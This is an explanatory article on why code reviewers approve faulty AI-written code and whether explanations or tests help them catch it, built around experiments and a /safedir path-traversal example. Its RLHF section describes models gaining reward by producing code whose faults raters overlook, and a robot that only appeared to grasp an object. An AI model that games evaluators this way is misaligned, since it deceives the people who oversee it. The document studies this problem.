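# Why reviewers approve wrong AI-written code, and whether explanations or tests help them catch it

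## What does a reviewer of AI-written code have to decide, and how is a wrong approval measured?

In code review, a second programmer reads a change to a program before the change becomes part of it. The author uploads the altered lines and a description of them, together called a pull request. Reviewers comment and ask for corrections, sometimes over several rounds, and then approve or reject the change. Many companies and open-source projects work this way, with varying strictness. At Google, where almost every change is reviewed, the reviewer approves a change by marking it "looks good to me", and so vouches that the code is understandable and does what its author claims.

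For most of the history of code review, a person wrote the change under review. AI tools at first only helped while a programmer typed. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, describe newer coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, that inspect a whole project, change its code and open the pull request, with varying amounts of human direction. The same model often writes both the code and its description, and may write the tests too. Diomidis Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, points out that a programmer who changes unfamiliar code unaided has to understand it first, or the change will not work. Reviewing AI-written code lacks this safeguard. A reviewer can approve a change that passed every automated check while wrongly believing they understand it, and nothing in the review procedure exposes the mistake.

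A reviewer has to decide whether the code meets the requirement, meaning what the person who asked for the code wants it to do.

### The /safedir example

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant for a function that opens only files inside the directory /safedir, with no other requirements. The assistant returns this Python code, with the explanation "The function refuses any file outside /safedir."

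```python
def open_file(path):
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(path)
```

The example adapts a task that Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave programmers in an experiment (*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, 2023).

Given /safedir/a.txt, the function correctly opens the file because the path starts with "/safedir". Given /etc/passwd, the list of user accounts on a Unix system, it correctly returns nothing because the path starts differently. The path /safedir/../etc/passwd also starts with "/safedir", so the function passes it to the operating system. The two dots mean "go up one directory", so the system goes up from /safedir to the top of the file tree, then down into /etc, and opens the same passwd file that the function rejected before.

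Security specialists call this fault path traversal. MITRE's *CWE-22*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, contains almost the same faulty line, with /safe_dir/ as the directory. The fix is to canonicalize the path before checking it, which means resolving every ".." and every symbolic link (a file that points to another location) to get the address of the real file. The wrong program differs from a correct one only in lacking this step, and the two behave identically on ordinary paths.

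The explanation repeats the requirement, but the code breaks it. A reviewer who compares the explanation with the requirement will find no conflict. The reviewer will find the error only by thinking of the two dots or happening to try them.

### What the code, the explanation and the tests can show

Only the code determines what the program does, so in principle a reviewer who reads it well enough can judge it with nothing more than the requirement. In practice, the reviewer has to work out what the code will do with inputs that nobody has listed, and the code may not contain all the information needed. In the /safedir case, the decisive fact is how an operating system interprets "..", which does not appear in the code at all. The reviewer may also lack the requirement. At Google, approving a change means confirming that the code does what its author claims. If that claim differs from what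 the requester wanted, a careful reviewer can still approve a wrong program.

An explanation is any text in ordinary language about what code does or why it is right, such as a comment beside the code, a chat reply, a pull request description or a displayed chain of reasoning. It can tell a reviewer what the change is for and where to look. But the code may not behave as described, and a report of checks does not prove that anyone performed them. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call such an account of steps taken "a narrative of due diligence rather than evidence." *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) documents descriptions of changes that are absent from the code and descriptions that understate how much the code changes, though it found a high degree of mismatch in only 1.7 percent of pull requests. The /safedir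 explanation would be hard to catch by looking for such mismatches, since the code does contain a check on the directory.

Explanations also differ in how closely they match the code. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) classifies comments on postcondition assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result and raise an error when it is not. One function in the paper returns the elements that two lists have in common. A correct assertion for it requires every returned element to be in both lists and the result to be sorted and free of repeats. An exact comment states all of those requirements and no others. An under-specified comment omits one, such as the ban on repeats. An over-specified comment adds a requirement that the assertion does not make, and an incorrect comment both adds and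 omits requirements. In these terms, the /safedir explanation is closest to over-specified, because it describes a stricter check than the code performs.

Tests give a different kind of evidence because they run the code. A unit test is a small program that runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. The source of the expected result is called the test oracle. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of providing one with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. For 1900, the function returns "false". Checking that result requires the rule that years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. The rule could come from a written specification, an independent program for the same job, a person's judgment, a language model's own knowledge, or the behavior of the code under test.

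Taking the expected result from the program's own behavior can hide a fault. Suppose a tester runs the /safedir function on /safedir/../etc/passwd, sees a file open and records "opens a file" as the expected result. The test will pass for as long as the fault remains. If the tester had worked from the requirement, the expected result would be "refuses" and the test would fail at once. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reviews earlier studies, which found that AI-written oracles tend to capture what a program does instead of what its makers intended.

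Even with a sound oracle, a test checks only its own input. Tests on /safedir/a.txt and /etc/passwd both pass even though the code is still faulty. Researchers who study automatic repair call a code change that passes the available tests a plausible patch, a term that doesn't imply the patch is correct. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) says that a pull request may come with a polished description and generated tests and still leave the reviewer unsure about unusual inputs.

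### Counting wrong approvals

Outside an experiment, it is hard to measure how often reviewers approve wrong code, because nobody has yet found the faults they missed. Experimenters instead choose programs or changes they already know to be right or wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones reviewers approve. For example, a reviewer given 100 changes, 20 of them wrong, might decide as follows.

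| | 80 right changes | 20 wrong changes |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | 76 | 10 |
| Rejects | 4 | 10 |

The reviewer decides correctly on 76 of the 80 right changes and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 86 percent. The false acceptance rate, the share of wrong changes that the reviewer judges to be right, is 10 out of 20, or 50 percent. The false rejection rate, the share of right changes that the reviewer rejects, is 4 out of 80, or 5 percent. Accuracy is high because most changes are right and the reviewer approves most changes. A reviewer who approved all 100 without reading them would be 80 percent accurate.

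A project's owner may care more about the share of approved changes that are wrong, which here is 10 out of 86, or about 12 percent. This share depends on how many of the submitted changes are wrong as well as on the reviewer. If only 5 changes in 100 were wrong, about 3 percent of the changes approved by the same reviewer, with the same two error rates, would be wrong. A low count of faults in approved code can therefore mean that the code's authors are good, even if the reviewer is no better at catching errors.

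Nor does a lower false acceptance rate prove a sharper reviewer. Imagine that the reviewer in the table grows suspicious, and now rejects 16 of the 20 wrong changes but also 17 of the 80 right ones. False acceptance falls from 50 to 20 percent, false rejection rises from 5 to 21 percent, and accuracy drops to 79, below that of the person who approves everything. Signal detection theory, which Chen and colleagues apply to AI systems that check other AI systems, separates the two things at work. Let *H* be the share of wrong changes rejected, *F* the share of right changes rejected, and *z* the function that turns a proportion into a score on the standard normal curve. Then

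*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well the reviewer tells wrong code from right. The criterion, *c*, measures how readily the reviewer rejects code, with a lower *c* meaning more readily. The reviewer in the table has a *d′* of about 1.64 and a *c* of about 0.82. After the reviewer becomes more suspicious, *d′* is still about 1.64, but *c* has fallen to roughly zero. The reviewer now rejects more code but is no better at telling wrong from right. This is why *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) says that a test of how people check AI work must count correct output left alone as well as errors caught.

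Kaufman and Murali showed 86 Python programmers assertions about short functions, with one correct and one incorrect assertion prepared for each function. The programmers recognized 74 percent of the correct assertions and 49 percent of the incorrect ones, so their false rejection rate was about 26 percent and their false acceptance rate about 51 percent. They judged claims about code, not whole programs, so these figures do not apply directly to pull requests.

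Papers sometimes use similar terms for opposite errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) use "false positive" for a wrong program that a person judges correct. Chen and colleagues count a rejection as the positive result, so their "false alarm" is a correct answer that the checker rejects.

### Reliance and confidence

Over-reliance means accepting an automated system's output when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) pairs it with under-reliance, which means rejecting output that is right, and distinguishes both from trust. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people about it, while reliance is behavior. A programmer may distrust an assistant and still accept its code to meet a deadline. When an AI system wrote the changes, the false acceptance rate is the natural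 measure of over-reliance, although a reviewer might have missed the same fault in a colleague's code. To tell whether the AI's explanation caused a wrong approval, an experimenter has to know how often people approve the same code without the explanation.

Calibration is how well a person's stated confidence matches how often that person is right. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) explains that a well-calibrated person who reports 70 percent confidence across many judgments is right about 70 percent of the time. A common measure, expected calibration error, groups judgments by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), an experiment on joint decisions with an AI that acted as a peer, higher expected calibration error was associated with less accurate final decisions (a correlation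 of −0.425).

Good calibration on average can hide overconfidence on the wrong changes. If the reviewer in the table declares 86 percent confidence in every decision, calibration over the 100 changes is perfect, but the reviewer is right on only half of the 20 wrong changes. Kaufman and Murali's programmers reported confidence of about 4 on a scale that ended at 5, whether the assertion they were shown was correct or not. Payment can also distort stated confidence. Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators in a way that discouraged answers of 50 percent, and they warn against reading the stated confidence as true probabilities.

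### Three claims that need different evidence

People who worry about AI-written code often treat three claims as one: that AI help makes code worse, that it makes people more confident in their code, and that explanations make people more likely to accept wrong code. Any one could be true while the other two were false.

An experimenter can test whether AI help makes code worse by giving an assistant to some programmers but not others, setting both groups the same tasks, and grading their code. Testing whether AI help makes programmers more confident also requires asking them how good they think their code is. Their answers mean little until they are compared with the grades, because programmers whose code has improved have reason to be more confident. Perry and colleagues measured both the code and the confidence, but their participants were writing programs with an assistant's help. They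 weren't reviewing finished changes, with explanations given to some and not others, so the experiment doesn't test the claim about explanations.

Testing that claim requires a different design, in which the code stays fixed and the explanation varies. Some reviewers see the /safedir function alone, others see it with the sentence about refusing outside files, and the experimenter counts approvals in each group. The experiment also has to include correct programs, because an explanation that raises approval of correct and wrong code alike has made reviewers more willing to approve without helping them tell the two apart.

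Evidence that reviewers like explanations does not show how often they approve wrong code. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), 111 master's students and 14 professionals compared two AI-written repairs for each of four real security faults. Besides correctness, participants favored repairs with a clear explanation of how they removed the fault. But both repairs in each pair had passed the relevant tests, and participants had to choose one and could not reject both. Their choices therefore provide some evidence of what makes a repair attractive, but they cannot be used to calculate a false acceptance rate.

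### When approval is the training signal

A wrong approval does further damage when it is used to train the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to imitate those ratings, and adjust the first model until its outputs score well. The second model's score is a proxy reward, which developers use because asking a person to rate every output would cost too much. Suppose a rater tries the /safedir function on a.txt and on /etc/passwd, reads the explanation and approves the code. The faulty program earns the same reward as one that canonicalizes the path, and training makes programs like it more likely. If raters approve half of all wrong programs, many faulty programs are rewarded, and the model can raise its score by writing code whose faults raters overlook. Wen and colleagues tested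 whether this happens. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes an early case outside code review, in which people were using feedback to train a robot to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that to the people watching it "only appeared to be grasping it".

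## Do programmers with AI assistants write worse code while feeling surer of it?

In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code on most tasks and felt surer of it on all of them. Other experiments had more mixed results. In one, an assistant made little difference to the number of serious security faults in C code. In another, professional programmers overrated the security of their code whether or not they had an assistant.

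### Five security tasks, with and without Codex

Perry and colleagues recruited 54 people for sessions of up to two hours. After dropping those who quit or failed a simple code-reading test, they had 47. Two thirds were undergraduates, 19 percent were graduate students and 15 percent were professionals. They randomly assigned 33 participants to a group with an AI assistant and 14 to a group without one. Both groups could run their code and search the web, and both knew that the problems concerned security.

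The assistant ran on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. (OpenAI later reused the name for a coding agent.) Participants typed a prompt into a side panel, and the model continued it with code that they could copy into their answers.

Two of the researchers read every solution, listed the mistakes and wrote separate grading rules for each task, because each had its own security risks. In the /safedir task, a secure solution stopped both ".." and symbolic links from leading outside the directory. A partially secure one stopped only one of them, and an insecure one stopped neither. Two raters then graded each solution independently. Their agreement on security, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was between 0.68 and 0.88. They graded correctness on a separate scale, so a program could open all the right files and still count as insecure.

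The researchers set six tasks but discarded one because its wording was too vague. The table gives the results for the other five. It omits solutions that received an intermediate grade or no grade.

| Task | Secure, with assistant | Secure, without | Insecure, with assistant | Insecure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% | 52% | 14% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
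| Open files only in /safedir (Python) | 12% | 29% | 73% | 50% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | 36% | 21% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% | 33% | 43% |

In the encryption task, people with the assistant more often used trivial ciphers, such as swapping each letter for another, and less often attached an authentication tag, which reveals tampering. One participant received code that used a sound method and computed a tag but never returned it. The participant concluded that the tag was unnecessary and submitted the code.

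The signing task required a digital signature, which proves who sent a message. The most common mistake in the assistant group was using a poor source of random numbers, which came with the library the code used. The assistant often used libraries that are described as insecure in their own documentation.

In the /safedir task, one participant first asked for a function that opens a file, then added an instruction not to open files outside the directory. The assistant returned the same faulty check as in the earlier example, and the participant accepted it. The assistant often wrote this check without canonicalizing the path. People who solved the task securely either knew about canonicalizing or came across it while searching the web. Perry and colleagues suspect that the assistant's users searched the web less.

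The database task involved a fault called SQL injection. If a function pastes a student's name straight into a database command, someone can enter a "name" that contains a command of their own, and the database will run it. Prepared statements prevent this by keeping data separate from commands, but the assistant often joined the pieces of text together. The researchers report in their text that 36 percent of solutions written with the assistant had this fault, compared with 7 percent of those written without it, but their table of grades puts the second figure at 21 percent. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the assistant made no difference. It is 0.041, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, if one of the 14 people without the assistant made the error, but about 0.3 if three did.

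The C task was a poor test of the assistant because it kept producing code in JavaScript or Go. Nobody copied its output directly. The assistant group made more integer overflow mistakes, in which a number grows too large for the space reserved for it, but the two groups' code was similarly secure overall.

### How strong is the result?

Some of the other comparisons rest on very few people. In the signing task, the 3 percent and 21 percent are one person out of 33 and three out of 14. The researchers' chi-squared test gives p = 0.039, but that test is unreliable with such small counts. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to small counts, gives about 0.07.

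Perry and colleagues also fitted a regression to each task, controlling for security training, student status and years of programming. The assistant's effect had a p-value below 0.05 only for encryption, at 0.018. Because running many tests produces some low p-values by chance, the researchers applied a correction that lowered the threshold for this result to 0.01, which it did not meet. When they pooled all five tasks, having the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure solution, with p = 0.056.

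The pattern is still some evidence, because the results on four of the five tasks went the same way and random assignment makes it unlikely that the assistant group simply contained weaker programmers. But the same 47 people did all the tasks, so the five results are not independent. The researchers also watched the screen recordings to trace where mistakes came from. In the /safedir task, 73 percent of the assistant group mishandled symbolic links in a way that involved the assistant's code, and 15 percent mishandled them without its involvement.

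Most participants were students whose grades and jobs did not depend on the outcome. Professional developers may know more about security and have better reasons to test their code. The model was also far weaker than the ones programmers use today. It continued text, whereas a current agent can inspect a project and run its own code.

An assistant's effect on security also depends on what people would have used without it. Copying code from a convenient source was a security problem before language models existed. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) describes a pre-AI laboratory study of 54 Android developers, in which those who used the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those who used official documentation or books.

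### Confidence without explanations

After each task, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they had solved it securely. The assistant group's average rating was higher on every task, including the four on which it produced fewer secure solutions. Among people who wrote insecure encryption code, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it, but the 2.0 comes from only two people.

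Within the assistant group, people with insecure solutions trusted the assistant more. In the /safedir task, their average rating of trust in it to produce secure code was 4.0, compared with 1.5 for people with secure solutions. In the signing task the averages were 3.53 and 1.0, though only one person had a secure solution. Trust may have led people to check less, or people who knew more about security may have both distrusted the assistant and corrected its code. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Secure solutions usually took work, since 87 percent of them differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced.

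Two participants' insecure code passed their own tests. One received a signing function that lacked an import statement, used the error messages to identify the missing library, wrote tests and submitted the code once it passed. The tests checked whether the function produced signatures, which did not reveal its weakness. The other, working in C, did not notice that the memory reserved for the result was one character too short or that a large number could overflow. Programmers who test only for correct output will miss such faults, and the same limit applies to reviewers who rely on tests.

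An explanation from the assistant is unlikely to have made these programmers so sure. Perry and colleagues describe a model that returned code without explaining why it was right, except in any comments the code contained. Participants hardly ever asked for an explanation, since only 1 percent of their prompts were questions. One participant, who knew little JavaScript, trusted the assistant on the assumption that it knew more. Another trusted the code because "it used library functions". The experiment is therefore evidence that people can be overconfident in AI-written code without an explanation to persuade them.

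### Other experiments on security

The one earlier controlled experiment had come out differently. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) gave 58 students, most of them in computer science, two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C. Memory mistakes are easy to make in C and often exploitable. Half the students saw short suggestions from a smaller Codex model as they typed, and the rest saw none. Three of the researchers then read all the submissions together, without knowing which group each came from, and marked the security faults.

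To see whether they could rule out a large increase in faults, the researchers used a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a treatment's side effects are tolerable. They set the limit at 10 percent more severe faults per line of code. For functions that compiled, they could rule out a larger increase (p = 0.04). For functions that also passed the basic tests, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.06), although the assisted group's average was lower there. The comparison also depends on the unit of counting, because the assisted group had slightly more severe faults per function that compiled, 2.21 against 2.09.

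Students in the assisted group still typed 60 percent of the lines in their programs themselves, and those lines held 63 percent of the faults, so suggested and handwritten code were about equally faulty. One common fault was storing the address of an item's name instead of copying the name, which leaves the list pointing at invalid memory if the program later frees the original. In most cases a suggestion introduced this fault. When the student made the mistake first, the model usually suggested it again, because it predicts the most likely continuation of the code already written.

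The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm in C, and their assistant supplied larger pieces of code in the tasks where they did find harm. Sandoval and colleagues asked students only about their background in the final questionnaire, so their experiment does not test the confidence result.

In a later experiment by Asare, Nagappan and Asokan with 25 students and professionals, GitHub's Copilot assistant improved security only on the more complex problem. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) cite that result in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* and measure both security and confidence among 44 professional developers. Each developer did two Java tasks, one with Copilot and one without, and the researchers varied the task order and which task was done with Copilot. By then, Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o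 model and included a chat window. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to let a desktop program read a user's Gmail account with permission, through a system called OAuth. The researchers told the developers that their code would be judged on security as well as correctness.

All the connection programs worked, but Copilot helped people finish the harder Gmail task, where 20 of 22 people produced a working program with it and 10 of 22 without it. Average time fell from 62 minutes to 23. Nobody wrote a fully secure solution, with or without Copilot. For example, none of the connection programs checked that the server's certificate belonged to the intended server, which lets an attacker intercept and read the traffic. Nineteen people without Copilot and 18 with it allowed outdated versions of the encryption protocol.

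When everyone fails, the share of fully secure solutions cannot show whether the assistant made things worse. The counts of particular mistakes are more informative, and they hardly differ between the two conditions. This is some evidence against a large harm, but with 22 people per condition on each task, the study could have missed a moderate one.

Most participants believed that their code was secure. Based on the percentages that Mousavi and colleagues publish, developers agreed or strongly agreed that they had solved the task securely for 31 of the 44 solutions written with Copilot and 31 of the 44 written without it. Developers recognized that their solution was insecure in eight cases without Copilot and only three with it, which hints at the earlier pattern, but the researchers found no statistically significant effect. The gap may also exist because more than half of the people who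 did the Gmail task without Copilot had no working program at the end, which gave them an obvious reason to doubt their code.

Unlike the Codex users, these developers got advice as well as code, because Copilot's chat replies contained both. One told Copilot to act as a security expert. It returned code that accepted any certificate, with a warning to replace that part before real use, and corrected the fault when the developer asked it to double-check security. Only one other participant deliberately mentioned security in a prompt. After the experiment, the researchers reopened 38 of the chats and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. It fixed the outdated encryption protocol in 13 of 14 cases, but it never mentioned several of the faults in the Gmail programs. Copilot could therefore have fixed some of the faults during the experiment if the developers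 had asked.

### Understanding code that a model wrote

People may know less about a program they generated than one they wrote, which would make them more likely to misjudge it. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested this in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* with 35 students, academic staff and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method unaided, produced a second by chatting with a language model, and only read the description of a third. The researchers checked the finished methods with their own tests. They then planted mutations, such as a plus sign in place of a minus or an off-by-one count, and asked participants to find them. For the third method, participants searched code they had never seen.

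| | Code they wrote | Code they generated | Code they had not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Estimated seconds per mutation found | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Marked places that held no mutation | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Participants took about 15 minutes on average to generate a method with the assistant and about 25 to write one themselves, so the assistant saved far more time than they later lost in the search. They also lost some accuracy, and the loss was greatest among those who kept most of the model's code and pasted the task description into their prompts. One participant described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done," and several admitted to checking the generated code only superficially.

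Reviewing an AI agent's pull request is most like the third column, where participants read unseen code. They missed a third of the mutations in that code even though they knew it contained some, and they raised more false alarms there. Someone reviewing a real change does not know whether it contains any errors.

The advantage of having written the code may not extend to a programmer's own mistakes. Participants said they found 59 percent of the mutations in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34 percent in generated code. Remembering the original helps when someone else has altered a correct program, but a programmer whose code was wrong from the start will remember the faulty version.

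The participants judged their own understanding fairly well. They rated how well they understood each method before they knew they would have to search the code, and those who gave higher ratings later found mutations faster. Of the 33 people with usable ratings, 12 said they understood their own code better than the generated code, three said the reverse and 18 saw no difference. These results are evidence against the idea that using an assistant keeps programmers from noticing what they don't understand, at least for a single short method. Oertel and colleagues also review other experiments, whose results on understanding differ. Shen and Tamkin found that developers who learned an unfamiliar Python library with AI help scored lower on a quiz about it, while Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI.

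Beginners have a harder time. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 32 students who had completed one programming course. For each of five problems, students read a description of a function and predicted its output for three inputs. They then read model-generated code for the problem and predicted its output for the same inputs. Half of the programs were wrong, and the researchers had warned the students that the code might contain bugs.

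In one problem, a function had to reverse each word in a list and sort the results. Given "cat" and "dog", it should return "god" and "tac". A faulty version reversed each word again after sorting and returned "dog" and "cat". A student who reasons from the description will predict "god" and "tac" for both versions.

The students got all three predictions right for 59 percent of the descriptions but only 32.5 percent of the programs, and they did significantly worse on wrong programs than on correct ones. Of the 32 students, 29 gave the same answer for the description and the code at least once when the code did something else. Only three said afterwards that they had assumed the code worked as described. This shows how readers can rely on a stated requirement instead of the code, even without an explanation claiming that the code is correct. Many students struggled with unfamiliar Python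 features, so some may have relied on the description because they could not follow the code. The experiment included no code written by people, so it cannot show whether AI-written code is harder to follow. Comments in the code had no significant effect on success, though the sample was too small to rule one out.

### Knowing about security and acting on it

Experienced programmers can follow the code and know the common faults, and may still fail to look for them. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and then watched 14 of them work with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model. The engineers chose among adding a feature, starting a project and fixing a bug, and the instructions did not mention security. By the researchers' main account, none of the 14 brought it up in their first prompt, although they had just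 spent an interview discussing it. (Elsewhere in the paper the figure is 12 of 14.)

Two engineers caught security problems that the task had not pointed out. One noticed that a function for updating user profiles took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could change someone else's profile by sending that person's identifier. The other fixed the assigned bug, then asked the model whether any security concerns remained, and learned of a way for attackers to overload the system. The remaining 12 either did not check for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws. Years of experience did not predict who caught a problem.

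Most of these engineers rated their trust in AI output between 4 and 7 out of 10, and several compared the model to a junior colleague whose work needs checking. They still relied on its code, which people can do without much trust. The sessions had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether AI caused the neglect, and engineers may take less care in a research exercise than in their jobs. One engineer was satisfied with the result but said it would not have been good enough at work.

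Bappy and colleagues attribute this mainly to how companies design and adopt AI assistants, rather than to engineers' ignorance or carelessness. An engineer asks for a function, the assistant supplies one that works, and the engineer thinks about security only during review, if there is time. People who write code by hand have to choose a hashing function or a way to check a path, and choosing can prompt them to think about security. An assistant makes these choices for them and shows only the result.

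Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025) built *HILDE*, a coding assistant that returns some of those choices to the user. A language model writes code in small pieces called tokens. At each step it assigns probabilities to many possible next tokens, and the user normally sees only the one it picks. HILDE highlights the important choices and lists the alternatives, with a short explanation of how each would change the program. For instance, if the model picks a weak hashing function to store a password, the user can open a list of other functions, read that one better resists brute-force guessing, and select it. HILDE then rewrites the rest of the code to fit.

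To decide what to highlight, HILDE has a second model judge how much each alternative would affect the program, and gives more weight to choices with serious consequences. Uncertainty alone is a poor guide because models are often uncertain about trivial matters, such as a variable's name, and confident about popular functions that are insecure.

The researchers tested HILDE with 18 programmers who regularly used AI assistants. Each did some tasks with HILDE and others with an ordinary code-completion assistant, and one task was a version of the /safedir problem. With HILDE, their code had significantly fewer vulnerabilities, and they caught and corrected significantly more faults in the model's suggestions. Most had little security training, so the improvement did not depend on existing expertise.

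The researchers picked tasks in which the model tended to produce vulnerable code, so HILDE's users had plenty to catch, but the study gives little indication of how often the highlights would lead someone to replace sound code. HILDE also combines highlights, alternatives and explanations, so the result does not show how much the explanations contributed. Unlike the usual explanations in a chat reply or pull request description, which normally justify one version of the code, HILDE's compare several.

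## Does an explanation help a reviewer tell wrong code from right?

An explanation that only describes code doesn't seem to help a reviewer much. In the largest experiment on the question, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues found that programmers judged AI-written assertions no more accurately with a comment than without one, and that incomplete comments made them more confident. Results were better in a smaller experiment on bug fixes, where the explanations recorded what happened when a tool ran the code.

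Kaufman and colleagues had publicly registered a prediction that comments would help. Their design comes close to the one needed to tell whether a comment informs people or persuades them. They kept each assertion fixed, changed the comment beside it, and used both correct and incorrect assertions. About two thirds of their 86 participants were professional developers.

### A wrong assertion that looks right

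Each participant saw a short Python function, a description of what it should do, and an assertion that a language model had written about its result. They had to decide whether the assertion was correct, meaning it would never raise an error when the function returned a proper result.

This is the incorrect assertion for the function described earlier, which returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. Here `l1` and `l2` are the two lists and `ret` is the function's result:

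```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
    if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

The assertion goes through the first list and keeps each value that also appears in the second list and appears exactly once in the result. It then sorts the kept values and requires the result to equal them. Suppose the lists are [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4]. The function correctly returns [1], but the assertion keeps both 1s from the first list because each meets the two conditions. It therefore compares [1] with [1, 1] and raises an error.

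The mistake is in the last condition, which counts how often the value appears in the result. A correct function never repeats a value in its result, so the condition is always true and removes nothing, even though it looks like it excludes repeats. The assertion is wrong only when the first list repeats a shared value. Neither of the two examples in the function's description has such a repeat, so a programmer who tried the assertion on both would see it pass.

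Only 10 percent of the people who judged this assertion recognized that it was wrong, while 92 percent recognized that the correct assertion for the same function was right. For another function, match_parens, 82 percent recognized that the wrong assertion was wrong, but only 18 percent recognized that the correct one was right. In both cases, people gave nearly the same answers whichever assertion they saw, so they could barely tell the two apart. These are extreme cases, and only about 14 people on average judged each assertion.

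Across all 26 functions, participants accepted 74 percent of correct assertions and 49 percent of incorrect ones. Their sensitivity was about 0.6, where zero means guessing, and their criterion was about 0.33, which means they leaned towards acceptance. Neither programming experience nor Python skill predicted who did better.

### What the comments changed

Kaufman and colleagues prepared five versions of each assertion. One had no comment, and the other four each had a different kind of comment: exact, under-specified, over-specified or incorrect. Each participant judged ten assertions in a mix of versions.

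An exact comment describes what the assertion does, even when the assertion is wrong. The /safedir explanation matched the requirement instead, which hid the fault. With an exact comment, a programmer can in principle find the mistake by comparing the comment with the function's description, without reading any Python. If explanations help at all, they should help when the comments are exact and the assertions are short.

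No kind of comment, even an exact one, significantly improved accuracy. The effect of comments did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect assertions. Participants spent longer on assertions with comments, between 105 and 115 seconds compared with about 94 seconds without one.

Participants did worse with under-specified comments than with exact ones. Their odds of a right answer were 58 percent of the odds with exact comments (p = 0.037). Accuracy was also lower with under-specified comments (54.3 percent) than with no comment (62.7 percent), but Kaufman and colleagues do not present this difference as statistically significant. Participants were nevertheless more confident with under-specified comments than with no comment (4.25 versus 3.99 on a scale from 0 to 5, p = 0.005).

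The confidence result is more reliable than the accuracy result because it would survive a correction for multiple comparisons, which Kaufman and colleagues did not make. More comparisons make a low p-value more likely by chance, so a standard correction lowers the threshold for significance. The accuracy result comes from comparing three kinds of flawed comment with exact ones, which would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and the result does not meet it. The confidence result comes from comparing four kinds of comment with none, and it meets the corrected threshold of 0.0125. The rise in confidence is small, though, at about a quarter of a point.

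The experiment also doesn't rule out a modest benefit from exact comments. An accuracy of 54.3 percent and an odds ratio of 0.58 together imply that people judged roughly 67 percent of assertions correctly with exact comments, compared with 62.7 percent with no comments. Each version received only about 140 judgments, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of that size.

Kaufman and colleagues did not find that the comments did most of their harm on incorrect assertions, which suggests that under-specified comments were not the main cause. Such comments could still mislead by leaving out the faulty part. If a comment on the list assertion didn't mention counting, a reader who relied on it would have no reason to examine the condition that fails.

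### How programmers reached their judgments

To find out how people made these decisions, Kaufman and colleagues asked 10 more programmers to think aloud while judging assertions about five of the functions. Seven were professionals. The researchers chose three functions for which survey participants had recognized one assertion far more often than the other, and two for which they had done about equally well on both. All the assertions had exact comments. The researchers identified five strategies:

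- Clause comparison: matching each requirement in the description with a part of the assertion.
- Logic walk-through: following the data through the assertion step by step.
- Positive examples: choosing an input and its proper result, and checking that the assertion passes.
- Negative examples: looking for an input and proper result on which the assertion fails.
- Intuition: deciding that the assertion seems right or wrong without checking it systematically.

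Participants often combined several of these. In 31 of the 50 responses, they began with the description or the comment and then read the code to confirm what they expected. The beginners described earlier may have gone wrong in a similar way when they predicted a program's output from its description but the code did something else.

Clause comparison works well when an assertion lacks a requirement. One function checks, among other things, that its inputs are whole numbers, and a participant quickly noticed that the assertion had no such check. The method is much weaker against the faulty list assertion, because each word of the description has a counterpart in the code, even though one of those counterparts does the wrong thing. "Sorted" corresponds to the call to `sorted`, "common" to the test of both lists, and "unique" to the count of one.

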